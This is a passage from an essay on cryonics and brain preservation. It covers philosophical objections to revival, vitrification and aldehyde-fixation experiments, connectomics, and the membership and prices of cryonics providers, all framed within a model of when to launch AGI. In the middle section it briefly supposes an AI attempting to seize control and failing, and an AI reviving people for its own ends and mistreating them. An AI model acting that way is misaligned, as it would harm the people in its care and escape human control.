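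Parfit's argument does not show that revival is worse than never dying, because it applies to ordinary survival too. Someone who lives for a thousand years without interruption may end up with few of their present memories and plans. If this kind of continuity is what matters, both lives are worth less, and revival is worth less than uninterrupted life only to the extent that preservation has damaged memory or character. Caring less about one's distant self works much like the discount rate in the timing model and weakens the case for haste in the same way.

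Chalmers leans towards thinking that destructive uploading preserves the person, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it. A healthy person could lose decades of life by uploading, while someone whose brain is already in storage has much less to lose. The same doubt therefore makes revival by uploading less valuable to the stored person, but gives them little reason to refuse it.

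### What interruption costs

*The Death Conundrum*, a chapter in Minerva's book on the ethics of cryonics, considers two accounts of why death is bad: it deprives people of future life, and it frustrates their desires. Successful revival would restore the future life, but it could not satisfy every desire. Someone who wanted to watch their children grow up, or look after a sick husband, would still have missed the chance. Their profession might have disappeared, and most of what they knew about managing everyday life might be useless.

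How large this loss is depends on how long the revived person lives and how much later years are discounted. Suppose grief and confusion made the first ten years after waking worth nothing. Out of 1,400 years, that is less than 1%. But at a discount rate of 3% a year, those ten years make up about a quarter of the value of life after revival. So people who give full weight to the distant future, as the strongest case for haste requires, can't consistently treat bereavement as a decisive objection to preservation.

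A revived person would also have lost more if preservation were used to justify a longer delay. At the model's death rate, about 65% of today's people would still be alive after 17 years, the best wait when the rescue probability is 50%. A person who died during that time and woke soon after the launch would probably find many relatives and friends still living. After 41 years, the best wait when the probability is 90%, only 36% of today's people would be alive.

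Revival would be better for people whose families were preserved too. A couple who both signed up could hope to resume their marriage, and parents could hope to find their grown children alive or in storage. If each partner had an independent 50% chance of revival, one who woke would find the other only half the time. In practice their chances would be linked, especially if they used the same organisation and method, so a revived partner would find the other more often than that.

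Parents might also fear that future authorities would wake a small child without her family, or wake the whole family but refuse the parents custody. They can leave instructions against this, but cannot enforce them while they are preserved. Preservation may also make it harder for the relatives left behind to mourn.

### Whether signing up is a bet with nothing to lose

Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher whose 1964 book launched cryonics, argued that freezing was better than burial even for doubters. With bad luck, he wrote, the frozen "will simply remain dead", so by his reasoning they could be no worse off than if they had been buried, and they might gain enormously.

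Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, rejects that argument even assuming that preservation costs nothing and has a reasonable chance of working. His first objection is that revival could leave a person in what he calls a trap situation, where their life has permanently stopped being worth living but they cannot end it. Future people or AI systems might revive someone as a research subject and ignore their suffering. Or a company might upload them to a virtual world they find unbearably tedious, run their mind at 10,000 times normal speed so that fifty calendar years feel like 500,000, and forbid them to leave because its residents are profitable.

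Story doesn't estimate the probability of such an outcome. Ettinger argues that there is nothing to lose, so Story only needs to show that the outcome is a real possibility, and he does.

The usual reply is that people who dislike the future can kill themselves. Ettinger gave this reply, adding that they could also go back into the freezer, and Ole Martin Moen repeated it in *The case for cryonics* (2015). But someone who is trapped can, by definition, do neither. Story also points out that suicide is hard even when it is possible, so someone could be miserable for years without being trapped.

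A second reply is that a society advanced enough to revive people would probably be too decent to torment them. Story answers that nobody can be sure of this, and that kind intentions might not be enough. For example, a virtual world might forbid suicide because most residents would later be glad of the rule, but a revived person from our century might be an exception.

Moen's main case for cryonics allows for risk. He argues that cryonics has a small but non-negligible chance of being technically feasible, and that even a small chance can make it rational because burial and cremation offer no chance of revival. His argument still holds despite Story's objection if good awakenings are likely enough to outweigh bad ones. But the comparison depends heavily on how long a trap might last. Suppose preservation gives a 25% chance of 1,400 good years, and a year in a trap is as bad as a good year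 is good. A chance of about one in 1,400 of the 500,000-year trap would then cancel the benefit.

It is reasonable to distrust that calculation because it relies on a tiny chance of a vast harm. But anyone who does should also distrust arguments that a small chance of revival is worth almost any sacrifice because the reward is vast. The bioethicist David Shaw, for instance, has compared cryonics to Pascal's wager on the grounds that its potential benefits are "virtually infinite".

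Story's second objection is that living in the distant future would probably be a transformative experience, one that changes what a person knows and wants so much that they cannot judge its value beforehand. Someone in 400 BCE could not have said whether life in the United States today would be good for them. So a person cannot assume that revival would benefit them, although curiosity about the future might still be a good reason to sign up.

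This objection also applies to people who want to reach superintelligence alive. Nobody knows what it would be like to be 900 years old in a world that machines had remade. But survivors would have time to adapt as the world changed, while a revived person would meet all the changes at once. As Minerva suggests, a revived person might also lack the cognitive or biological tools that everyone else used to cope.

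Story also puts the price of signing up at $80,000 or more, usually paid through life insurance, and notes that some people choose to die early so that their brains are in better condition. Buben and Stokes think that people who sign up are almost certainly wasting their money, but that this is no more objectionable than buying a very expensive burial. They think this because they estimate a low chance of success. Someone who thinks the chance is one in four, and who can afford the insurance, has a strong reason to sign up unless they are unusually afraid that revival would go badly.

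### Stored people under different AI outcomes

A good AGI launch within a few decades would be the best outcome for preserved people. They might be revived around 2050 instead of centuries later, so they would lose less of their social world. The same technology could also treat the illnesses that killed them and help them adjust.

A catastrophe, at least as the timing model defines it, would end preserved people's chances along with everyone else's. Some advocates have imagined that an AI with no concern for human welfare might still keep preserved brains as historical records, or to trade with aliens who would like to meet us, but even they place little hope in these possibilities. If these possibilities count in favour of preservation, Story's objection should also count against it, because an AI that revived people for its own purposes might treat them very badly.

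AI progress might also stall. Revival would then have to wait for slower research, perhaps for centuries, and the organisations storing the preserved people would have to last that long. Preservation would no longer be a reason for caution about AI, because no dangerous launch would be approaching, but it might still let people escape death.

Middling outcomes are harder to assess. An AI might try to seize control and fail, causing a war, and governments might then ban civilian AI and continue the research themselves. Or AI systems might win legal rights, and new laws might restrict the training of better ones. Stored people could remain preserved through either outcome, but they would depend on working supply chains and on whoever controlled the revival technology. *Cryonics for all?* (Thau, 2020) considers the objection that those who revive preserved people might make them suffer. This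 danger seems greater in middling outcomes than after a good launch, because the people in charge might have little reason to honour old contracts.

Nectome, a company that preserves people with aldehydes, offers a partial safeguard against being trapped in a bad future. Clients can specify which kinds of world events would make continued storage too risky, and the company is prepared to cremate them if those events occur. But staff would have to recognise the danger and act before they lost control of the bodies, and a cautious client might lose a good future because of a crisis that soon passed. Supporters of Nectome also say that fixed bodies could stay preserved in Arctic permafrost if the company failed. That would protect them from a breakdown in supplies, but would leave nobody to cremate them.

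### Scaling down the rescue probability

Someone who thinks a revived life would be worth less than an uninterrupted one can multiply s by the revived life's relative value. If they value revival half as much as uninterrupted survival, a 50% chance of revival counts as 25% in the formula.

If future years aren't discounted, grief alone could hardly justify so large a reduction, since it would have to outweigh 700 good years. Doubts about identity could justify it. Suppose someone is sure that repair would bring them back, but gives only a 40% chance that an emulation would be them and expects 75% of revivals to be emulations. Revival is then worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 55%, of ordinary survival to them. The risk of waking to a bad life lowers the figure further. If one awakening in ten led to a life as long as a good one, and as bad as that one is good, this alone would reduce the value of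 revival to 80% of ordinary survival.

The table shows how halving changes the best launch date if the catastrophe risk today is 50%, safety improves by 10% a year and nobody discounts the future.

| Rescue probability (s) | Best wait if revival has full value | Best wait if revival has half value | Immediate launch is best below this risk, at half value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 years | 11 years | 17% |
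| 50% | 17 years | 12 years | 14.5% |
| 90% | 41 years | 16 years | 11% |
| 100% | No limit | 17 years | 10% |

Halving the value of revival makes little difference when preservation is unlikely to work, but it removes the case for very long delays. Even if preservation saved everyone who died, the best wait would be only 17 years, because people who died before the launch would still lose half the value of a very long life.

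The decision to sign up depends less on how good revival would be. For the person in the earlier example with a 25% chance of revival, halving the value of revival cuts the gain from about 60 expected years to about 30, which is still large.

When the calculation covers a whole population, the reduction should apply only to people who would accept preservation. Those who would refuse it because they think revival is worthless are already excluded from s, so reducing s further because of them would count their doubts twice.

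## Laboratory experiments on preserved brains

Any estimate of the rescue probability depends on assumptions about the condition of the stored brain, and laboratories can test part of these without reviving anyone. Their experiments bear on three separate claims: that preservation keeps the brain's structure, that a preserved brain can work again, and that someone could read a particular memory out of it. Evidence for one claim gives little support to the others. For example, a chemically fixed brain can keep its structure almost perfectly but never work again, and a rewarmed brain slice can pass signals normally even though nobody knows whether it still holds anything the animal had learned.

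### What would have to survive

Neurons signal to one another at synapses, junctions typically about 100 nanometres across. On the usual view, long-term memories are stored in the pattern and strength of these connections, because learning makes some synapses grow and others shrink. Akihiro Goto and colleagues reported evidence for this in *Science* in 2021. When they used light to disable a protein that synapses need in order to enlarge, mice lost a memory they had just formed.

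Larger synapses tend to be stronger, so good electron-microscope images should show the wiring and, roughly, how strong each connection is. They would not show some other things that affect a neuron's behaviour, such as the receptors in its membrane, which of its genes are active, and chemicals that drift between cells without crossing a synapse. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. But when Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated its neurons one at a time in a 2023 study, the signals often spread differently from what biologists would predict from the wiring, partly because some travelled outside the synapses. Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist who studies these worms, argued in 2015 that such molecular details help to make each person an individual, and that a connectome leaves them out.

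Advocates of preservation reply that a preserved brain contains far more than a connectome. A fixative locks most proteins in place, including ones too small to identify in the images, so a future scanner might find them. They also argue that the brain stores information redundantly, so someone could infer damaged parts from intact ones. Both replies are plausible, but nobody can say how much molecular detail a memory depends on until someone has extracted one.

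Researchers can't yet revive a preserved person and question them, so they use substitute tests. *Brain Freeze*, by Aurelia Song and Charlie Dever, describes two. Under the older standard, reversibility, a procedure is good if an animal can survive its steps. The cryonicists Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf replaced dogs' blood with a washout solution, cooled the dogs to just above freezing and revived them, and the dogs later ran around the laboratory. But the dogs received no antifreeze and never went below freezing, so the experiment left out the steps most likely to do harm.

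The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth proposed the other standard, informational integrity, in 2010. A brain meets it if the synapses look as they would in a living brain, whether or not the cells are alive. In practice, judges check whether the tissue is traceable, meaning that they can follow the thin branches of neurons from a synapse back to the cells they belong to. Song, who co-founded Nectome, prefers this standard. One advantage is that tests can already show that a preserved brain fails it. But passing shows only that the wiring is there, which does not settle the dispute over molecules.

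### Vitrification and the shrunken brain

Single cells such as sperm can survive freezing, but organs do much worse because ice crushes and tears the connections between their cells. A thawed kidney fails even when most of its cells are alive. *Cryopreservation of brain cell structure*, a review of 97 studies, found that very rapid cooling can vitrify brain tissue, meaning solidify it without ice, and preserve its structure in excellent detail, but only in thin samples. A whole brain cools too slowly, so it needs a high concentration of antifreeze chemicals, called cryoprotectants, to keep ice from forming.

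Those chemicals have to enter through the brain's blood vessels, whose walls form a tight seal known as the blood–brain barrier. Water crosses this barrier faster than cryoprotectants do. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a LessWrong review of a 2026 preprint by the cryobiologist Greg Fahy and colleagues, explains that the vitrification solution M22 has about 100 times the osmotic concentration of blood plasma, so it draws water out of the tissue. As a result, the brain shrinks away from the skull and loses at least half its weight. Cryonics organisations treat this shrinkage as a sign that the perfusion, the pumping of fluid through the vessels, went well.

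The shrinkage also makes the result very hard to check. Fahy's team, at the company 21st Century Medicine, perfused rabbit brains with M22 for an hour, vitrified them, rewarmed them and then fixed them for microscopy. There was no visible ice damage, and synapses were recognisable. But according to the abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the shrinkage was enough to "distort and obscure neuroanatomical detail". The tissue might be intact and only compressed, or the compression might hide torn membranes.

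To find out, the team perfused other rabbit brains with M22 and then partly diluted it before fixing them. At a concentration of 5 moles per litre, the tissue was still badly shrunken. At 3 moles, the neurons looked much more normal, though the LessWrong reviewer could not always tell whether a shape was one nerve branch or two. At 1 mole, some synapses looked excellent, but other neurons had burst, which the team blames on removing the chemicals too quickly. Fahy's group reports that it can now wash out all the M22 without this damage by adding substances that balance the pressure. It has not yet published the images, which matter more than anything in the preprint because they could show whether a vitrified brain is traceable once it returns to its normal size.

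The preprint also describes small samples from the brain of a 73-year-old man with cancer, which spent four years in liquid nitrogen. After partial dilution the cells regained their general shapes, but the team examined the rehydrated samples only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether the connections survived.

### Fixing the brain first

Song thought that neuroscientists could fix a brain almost instantly but could not preserve it for a century, while cryonicists could store a brain indefinitely but damaged it in the process. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines their methods. Song (credited as McIntyre) and Fahy published it in the journal *Cryobiology* in 2015.

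The experimenter first pumps glutaraldehyde through the arteries of an anaesthetised animal. The chemical links neighbouring proteins into a mesh, which kills the animal, stops metabolism and halts decay. Fixed tissue remains stable for months, but molecules outside the mesh, such as the fats in cell membranes, would slowly drift, so long storage still requires cold. The experimenter then adds cryoprotectant, raising its concentration over several hours while the mesh holds everything in place. Song found that slow loading alone did not get enough cryoprotectant across the blood–brain barrier, and the published recipe uses a little detergent to make the barrier leakier. Finally, the experimenter stores the brain at about −135 °C, where it turns to glass.

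Getting this to work in rabbits took Song about nine months. Adapting it to pigs took a day.

Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation had offered $100,000 for preserving a whole mammal brain with its connectome intact, by a method likely to keep it intact for at least a hundred years. Song's team won the small-mammal prize with a rabbit in 2016 and the large-mammal prize with a pig in 2018. Fight Aging! reported in *Large Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Won Using a Method of Vitrifixation* that the large-mammal prize required synaptic connectivity across the entire brain.

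The checking was unusually strict. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund*, Song describes a three-day session in which Hayworth watched her preserve, vitrify and rewarm both brains and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. He then cut and scanned the samples himself at a resolution of 8 to 16 nanometres, choosing pieces at random from different regions because nobody can scan a whole brain at that resolution. He and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist at Princeton, traced neurons through the three-dimensional images and agreed that the brains met the standard. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* lets anyone view a selection of the images, which is useful because Song had volunteered for the Foundation before she entered.

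The prizes are good evidence that the wiring of a large brain can survive preservation. They are not evidence that anyone could recover a memory from the brain or make it work again, and fixation rules out the latter by any present method. The hundred years of storage were inferred from chemistry. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images*, the rabbit brain came out of storage the following day, though the inference is safe at −135 °C. A more serious limitation is that the animals were alive when the glutaraldehyde reached their brains, and the law does not allow anyone to do that to a human patient.

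### After the heart stops

Human preservation can begin only after a legal declaration of death, and by then the brain has been without oxygen for at least a few minutes. This damages cells and makes the brain harder to perfuse. As *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026) explains, debris blocks the blood vessels, swollen cells press on them, the muscle-like cells around the vessels contract, and eventually the vessel walls break down. Parts of the brain then receive no preservative.

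Darwin and Leaf varied the delay between death and perfusion in cats. Brains perfused straight after death looked good. After a 30-minute delay, many still looked good under a light microscope, but an electron microscope showed extensive damage at the synapses. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim of good preservation based on light microscopy alone.

Song spent nine years adapting her method to work after death. *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (2026), a Nectome preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, describes the results. The team used pigs, whose hearts and brain vessels resemble ours, and began the procedure some minutes after cardiac arrest. They flushed out the blood, pumped in aldehydes, added cryoprotectant and cooled the brain. The preprint reports traceable whole brains and estimates that the washout must begin within about 14 minutes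 of the heart stopping. Song uses a limit of 12 minutes. The surgery took four and a half minutes in one pig, so a team can meet that limit if it is beside the animal when it dies.

Nectome also tried to show an outsider that the method works. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants, watched Song give a rat a blood thinner, wait five minutes after its heart stopped, and then spend nine hours preserving it. She stored half of the brain at −32 °C and left the other half in an oven at 60 °C overnight. Critch picked four slices from each half at random and took them to a laboratory at Berkeley for imaging. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged both halves traceable and almost equally well preserved, and recommended a $550,000 investment in the company. The demonstration used only one rat and was not blinded, but Critch was free not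 to recommend the investment.

According to the preprint, brain structure should last for thousands of years in storage well below freezing but far warmer than liquid nitrogen, which would be cheaper. Future Timeline (2026) gives the temperature as about −35 °C. Song and Dever give the rule of thumb that reactions run half as fast for every 10 °C of cooling. By that rule, the oven test's twelve hours at 60 °C are equivalent to only about ten months at −32 °C. Reactions may slow down more sharply than the rule implies, but the claim of thousands of years still rests on theory.

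The 14-minute limit is less firm than it sounds. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published experiments and found that perfusion gets worse as the delay grows, but with no consistent point at which it suddenly fails. Some studies achieved partial perfusion after 30 or even 60 minutes, often with cooling or drugs that raise blood pressure. Two of the reviewers work with Nectome, which makes their reluctance to endorse a sharp cutoff more persuasive. Other researchers have restored circulation in small vessels and some cell activity in pig brains four hours after death. But partial perfusion is a much lower standard than traceability. Song judges that none of the human brains she preserved after an appreciable delay is traceable, including one she reached in about 90 minutes.

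The delay matters a great deal for the argument about AI because most people do not die with a surgical team present. Suppose that one death in twenty took place under conditions good enough for Nectome's method, that everyone preserved this way eventually came back, and that nobody else did. The rescue probability for the whole population would then be 5%. In the timing model, with a catastrophe risk of 50% today and safety progress of 10% a year, this would lengthen the best wait by about six months. Extending the window from minutes to hours would therefore strengthen the argument more than sharper images would.

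### Signals from rewarmed tissue

Fixation gives up on restarting the brain. Vitrification does not, and the best evidence that a vitrified brain might work again is recent.

In 1966 Isamu Suda and his colleagues reported electrical activity in cat brains stored for months at −20 °C, and in 1974 they reported it in brains stored for years. Researchers still dispute these results. Later teams recovered living cells from frozen brain tissue, but freezing destroyed many of the synapses. Vitrification works better than freezing in small pieces of tissue. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* found that human organoids, tiny clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, had much the same electrical activity after rewarming as organoids that had never been cooled. However, organoids have no memories, and they are small enough for cryoprotectants to soak in from outside.

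German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) went further with adult mice in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*. They cut the hippocampus, which mammals need to form many kinds of memory, into slices about a third of a millimetre thick. They moved the slices through increasingly strong baths of cryoprotectant, cooled them at an estimated 130 °C per second on a copper block chilled with liquid nitrogen, and stored them for between ten minutes and a week. Then they rewarmed the slices almost as fast as they had cooled them and washed out the cryoprotectant in stages.

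The slices showed some swelling under the electron microscope at first, but within hours they looked like untreated tissue. They used about a quarter less oxygen than fresh slices, but so did slices soaked in the same chemicals and never cooled below −10 °C, which suggests that the damage came mostly from the chemicals. Neurons fired and signals crossed the synapses, though some neurons had become harder to excite.

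The team also tested long-term potentiation, the lasting increase in a synapse's strength after intense stimulation, which many neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. In one pathway the response grew by 38% in vitrified slices and 58% in fresh ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven or eight slices in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. In a second pathway the vitrified slices strengthened more than the fresh ones.

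Whole brains were much harder to preserve. When the team perfused mice with gradually stronger cryoprotectant, the brains shrank to about 45% of their normal mass and gave no response after rewarming. When the team instead alternated full-strength cryoprotectant with a solution that put some water back, the brains stayed at about 70% of normal mass. The team stored these brains at −140 °C for up to eight days, rewarmed them and cut slices from the hippocampus. About one attempt in three gave usable slices, in which synapses could still strengthen. German and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the failed attempts may make the results look better than they were.

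Their finding about shrinkage raises a concern about conventional cryonics, in which brains commonly lose half their weight or more. The concern is limited because only two mouse brains shrank to 45%, and a brain that cannot restart may still contain its information. But it is odd to keep treating severe shrinkage as a sign of success when the best functional experiment so far worked only after the team reduced the shrinkage.

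The study did not revive any mice. The slices naturally deteriorate after 10 to 15 hours, so nobody knows whether the cells would have lived longer. The mice also had not spent hours dying of an illness before the procedure began. In *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, lead researcher Alexander German told BBC Science Focus that the study was "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis".

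### Whether a memory survives

Long-term potentiation shows that rewarmed tissue can still change in the way learning requires, but not that it has kept what the animal had learned. The only direct evidence that a memory can survive vitrification comes from worms.

In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015), Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco exposed newly hatched worms to benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds. Worms exposed to a smell at this age are more strongly drawn to it as adults. The researchers vitrified the worms at the next larval stage, revived them, and tested whether they crawled toward the smell as adults. The vitrified worms had kept the preference, as had worms that the researchers froze slowly.

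This experiment tests what people who sign up for cryonics care about, since the same animal is stored, revived and still remembers. But a worm larva is a fraction of a millimetre long, so cryoprotectants reach every cell easily and the whole body cools almost at once, and biologists routinely keep this species in freezers. A preference for one smell, in a nervous system of a few hundred cells, is also much simpler than a person's memory of their wedding. The result refutes the idea that deep cold necessarily erases memory, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a human brain could survive the chemicals, the shrinkage and the delay.

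Nobody has reported reading a learned memory out of a fixed brain. Researchers can already label the neurons that are active while a mouse learns to fear a place, and later make the living mouse freeze by switching those neurons on. But they already know what the memory is because they trained the mouse, and they need the living animal to recall it. Decoding a fixed brain would mean working out from its structure alone what the animal had learned, for example which of two smells it associated with food. Aspirational Neuroscience, a group that Hayworth helps to run, offers a prize for doing this.

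The table shows how far each line of work had got by October 2026.

| Animal and method | Structure | Function | A specific memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm larva, vitrified or frozen | Good enough for the animal to live | The whole animal recovers | A learned preference persists in behaviour |
| Mouse hippocampal slices, vitrified | Looks normal within hours | Returns for hours | Not tested |
| Mouse whole brain, vitrified | About 30% lighter before storage | Returns in slices, in about one attempt in three | Not tested |
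| Rabbit whole brain, vitrified without fixative | Synapses visible, tracing not shown | Not shown | Not tested |
| Rabbit and pig, fixed while alive, then vitrified | Traceable in the samples examined | Lost | Nobody has decoded one |
| Rat and pig, fixed within minutes of death | Traceable, according to Nectome and Critch | Lost | Nobody has decoded one |

### Mapping and emulating brains

Someone whose brain was chemically fixed would probably have to be revived by emulation, so their prospects depend on progress in connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring. In 2024 the FlyWire project, to which Seung was a major contributor, published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The next year the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and more than 500 million synapses.

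A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Shafaq News, reporting on Nectome's pig experiment, notes that the detailed map of one small region of a mouse brain took about seven years, and that a human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's. Repeating that work a million times is not feasible, so scanning would have to become enormously faster and cheaper. Much of the labour has gone into correcting errors in how software traces the branches, and better AI should reduce it. This part of the problem fits Zeleznikow-Johnston's argument because it requires engineering on a huge scale, which a superintelligence might plausibly supply, and the brain can stay in storage until then.

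To turn a wiring map into an emulation, researchers also need rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues tried very simple rules on the fly's wiring, giving every neuron the same basic properties and guessing from its appearance which chemical signal it used. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and help to start the fly feeding. This is encouraging for people who believe that wiring carries most of the information. But feeding is innate, and its circuit is much the same in every fly. An emulation of a person would need to include what that person had learned, and the model did not reproduce anything this particular fly had learned.

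The worm's connectome has been available for about forty years, but no simulation yet reproduces everything a living worm does. Most of the missing information is about how its neurons behave, which researchers can measure in living worms but can't yet deduce from fixed ones. If they worked out the general rules for doing so for each type of neuron, those rules might apply to every preserved brain of that species. For human brains, researchers would also have to find out how much the rules vary between people.

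### The cryobiologists' objections, and the choice of method

Many cryobiologists think this is too little evidence to justify preserving people. The Society for Cryobiology, the field's professional body, calls storing dead people in the hope of restoring them speculation rather than science. João Pedro de Magalhães, a biologist at the University of Birmingham, told reporters that Nectome's technique looks more like a way to keep tissue for research than a route to immortality. Advocates can accept that description of the evidence and still think the gamble is worth taking, but critics are right to object when they cite a sharp image of a pig's synapse as evidence that revival is possible.

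Another objection is that large organs are harder to preserve and rewarm than thin slices. A thin slice takes up cryoprotectant from every side and changes temperature in seconds. A large organ has to take it up through its vessels, and if some parts warm faster than others, the tissue can crack or form ice during rewarming. Teams have vitrified and rewarmed rat hearts, livers and kidneys by heating them more evenly, but a human brain is far larger than any of these. German and colleagues say their own methods are already close to the limit of the tissue size they can handle. This matters most for biological revival. Someone who only wants a readable brain could tolerate a few clean cracks, since a scanner might match the two sides, and could leave the brain cold until better warming methods exist.

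Vitrification leaves open the possibility that the original brain could live again, and mouse tissue has regained electrical activity after being vitrified. Nobody knows how to reverse fixation, and doing so would require rebuilding the brain almost molecule by molecule. But fixation has produced brains whose connections independent judges could trace, which vitrification alone has not. Fixation also gives researchers more time. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, for instance, they kept pig and human brains in formalin for at least a month before continuing.

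Defenders of plain vitrification answer that shrinkage squeezes structures together without destroying them, and that information is very hard to erase. A superintelligence might work out the original arrangement from the compressed one. Nectome's supporters reply that almost anything is recoverable in that sense, since under the laws of physics even burning a brain does not destroy its information. The practical question is how hard recovery would be, and nobody can tell by looking at tissue that is too compressed to trace. This reply seems right that people should prefer a method whose results they can check, but it does not show that vitrified brains have lost information.

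No one has fairly compared the two methods under the conditions in which most people die, either. Nectome's good results come from animals that it reached within minutes, while the human samples in Fahy's preprint came from a man who had been short of oxygen for two days before he died and whose perfusion began three hours after death. Blocked vessels keep out fixative as well as cryoprotectant. When perfusion fails, a team can still soak the brain in fixative, but the chemical takes a long time to reach the middle. In *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, pathologists soaked a patient's brain about 20 hours after death and could still see synapses, though the tissue was full of small holes.

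If Fahy's group publishes images of fully rehydrated rabbit brains, and independent judges can trace them, vitrification will have met Hayworth's standard while keeping the chance of biological revival. The case for fixing first would then depend mainly on which method works better after a delay. For now, fixation has better evidence behind it for a person who expects to come back by emulation, if a team can reach them in time. A person who counts only a living brain as themselves has no reason to choose it.

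## The record of cryonics organisations: members, patients and storage

In the best animal experiments, a skilled team controls every step from before death until the brain is in storage. Cryonics organisations have worked with human patients since the 1960s, under much worse conditions. Their records give some idea of how many people use preservation, how soon after death a team reaches them, and how reliably patients stay in storage.

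### Members and patients

Two American non-profits hold most of the world's preserved people. Alcor, founded in 1972, is in Scottsdale, Arizona. The Cryonics Institute, which Ettinger founded in 1976, is in Clinton Township, Michigan. Tomorrow Bio, a Berlin company founded in 2020, keeps its patients at a foundation in Switzerland.

| Provider | Members signed up | People in storage | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
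| Alcor | 1,442 | 248 | February 2025 |
| Cryonics Institute | 1,995 | 268 | March 2025 |
| Tomorrow Bio | more than 750 | 20 | March 2024 |

The figures come from CryoComparisons' *All American Cryonics Providers*, an unsigned guide for customers, but other sources broadly agree with them. The reference publisher EBSCO reports that Alcor had more than 260 patients by 2026. The Cryonics Institute (2024) reported 264 human patients, 269 pets and 2,255 members on 1 December 2024. The membership figure probably includes the patients, since subtracting them leaves 1,991.

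Several smaller providers also store people. Sparks Brain Preservation, formerly Oregon Cryonics, is in Salem, Oregon. KrioRus operates in Russia, Yinfeng in China and Southern Cryonics in Australia. Nectome's service for human clients is still very small. Together these providers probably hold between 100 and 200 people, which would make the world total around 700.

Alcor had 193 patients in June 2022, according to its *Membership Statistics* (2022), and has since added about 20 a year, including a few transferred from storage elsewhere. If all providers together preserve 60 people a year, which is probably an overestimate, they preserve about one in a million of the 62 million people who die each year.

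In the timing model, preserving 1% of the dead with a 25% chance of revival lengthened the best wait by about nine days. Preserving one in a million, with the same chance of revival, lengthens it by little more than a minute. There are also too few members to expect a sudden rise in the share preserved. The three main providers have about 4,200 between them, or one person in two million.

### Growth and prices

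Alcor had 50 members in 1985, according to doc.surf's *Alcor Life Extension Foundation*. By the end of 2019 it had 1,287, a growth rate of about 10% a year. From then until February 2025, membership grew by about 2% a year. The three providers' membership would take about a century to reach 1% of today's population at the earlier rate, and more than four centuries at the later rate.

Tomorrow Bio gained its first 750 members in four years, which suggests that a new provider can grow faster, at least when starting from nothing. Some sympathisers might also join later. In a survey described by the Cryonics Society, nearly half the respondents either had not finished signing up or meant to do so "eventually".

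Prices vary a great deal, mainly because some include a team at the bedside and some do not.

| Provider | Whole body | Head or brain only | Membership dues | Bedside team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor | $220,000 | $80,000 | $15 a year for each year of an adult's age | Included |
| Cryonics Institute | $28,000 | Not normally offered | $120 a year, or $1,250 once | About $60,000 extra |
| Tomorrow Bio | €200,000 | €60,000 | From €25 a month | Included |

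People who choose the cheaper option assume that the brain holds everything that makes them who they are, and that whoever can revive it can also supply a body.

In 1981 Alcor charged $60,000 to preserve a whole body and $25,000 for a head. By 2022 the prices were $200,000 and $80,000 (Alcor 2022). American consumer prices also slightly more than tripled, so the real price of preservation barely changed in four decades, perhaps because there were never enough cases for economies of scale.

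Most members pay with life insurance and name the cryonics provider as beneficiary. CryoComparisons estimates that a healthy 35-year-old might pay $25 to $45 a month for a $200,000 policy. That price is for term insurance, which expires after a fixed number of years, and most 35-year-olds will outlive the term. Alcor requires lifelong cover, which costs considerably more.

Inflation also erodes the value of fixed policies. Someone who bought a $60,000 policy in 1981 and never increased it would have been $140,000 short of Alcor's whole-body price in 2022. Alcor's plan that year included measures for members whose funding had fallen behind. People often sign up decades before they die, so any provider that relies on fixed policies will face the same problem.

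### From an ideal case to a typical one

Joe Hovey, who handled Alcor's finances for many years, was preserved under conditions about as good as current practice allows. He lived near the facility, and a team was standing by at his home when he died in March 2024. Alcor's magazine *Cryonics* (2024) reports that his preservation went well.

Few members live so close. In mid-2022, 203 of Alcor's 1,384 members lived outside the United States, including 75 in Canada and 42 in the United Kingdom. For a distant member, Alcor has to guess when death is near and send people in time. Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums* describes an intermediate level of help, on site or remote, for when staff see a medium risk of death within about seven days. Doctors often can't predict a death that precisely, so the team may come too early and wait for days while other members need it,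 or arrive after the brain has already been warm and without oxygen for hours.

Even a team that arrives in time needs the hospital's cooperation, and if the hospital refuses, the condition of the brain may depend on which staff are on shift. Michael Benjamin, an engineer who has analysed Alcor's case records, told *Cryonics* about a hospital that would not let the team touch the patient after death. One nurse helped anyway, giving five or ten minutes of chest compressions and a drug to stop the blood clotting.

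Sudden deaths are harder still. In April 2026 a vehicle struck Mike Perry, who had worked at Alcor since 1987, and he died in intensive care the next morning. The Cryonics Society's *TODAY* (2026), a page of news items, reports that Alcor's team stood by throughout and took him to the facility immediately after his legal death. It helped that the hospital was nearby and that Alcor was hosting more than thirty medical and emergency professionals for training that week, but it was also handling two other cases.

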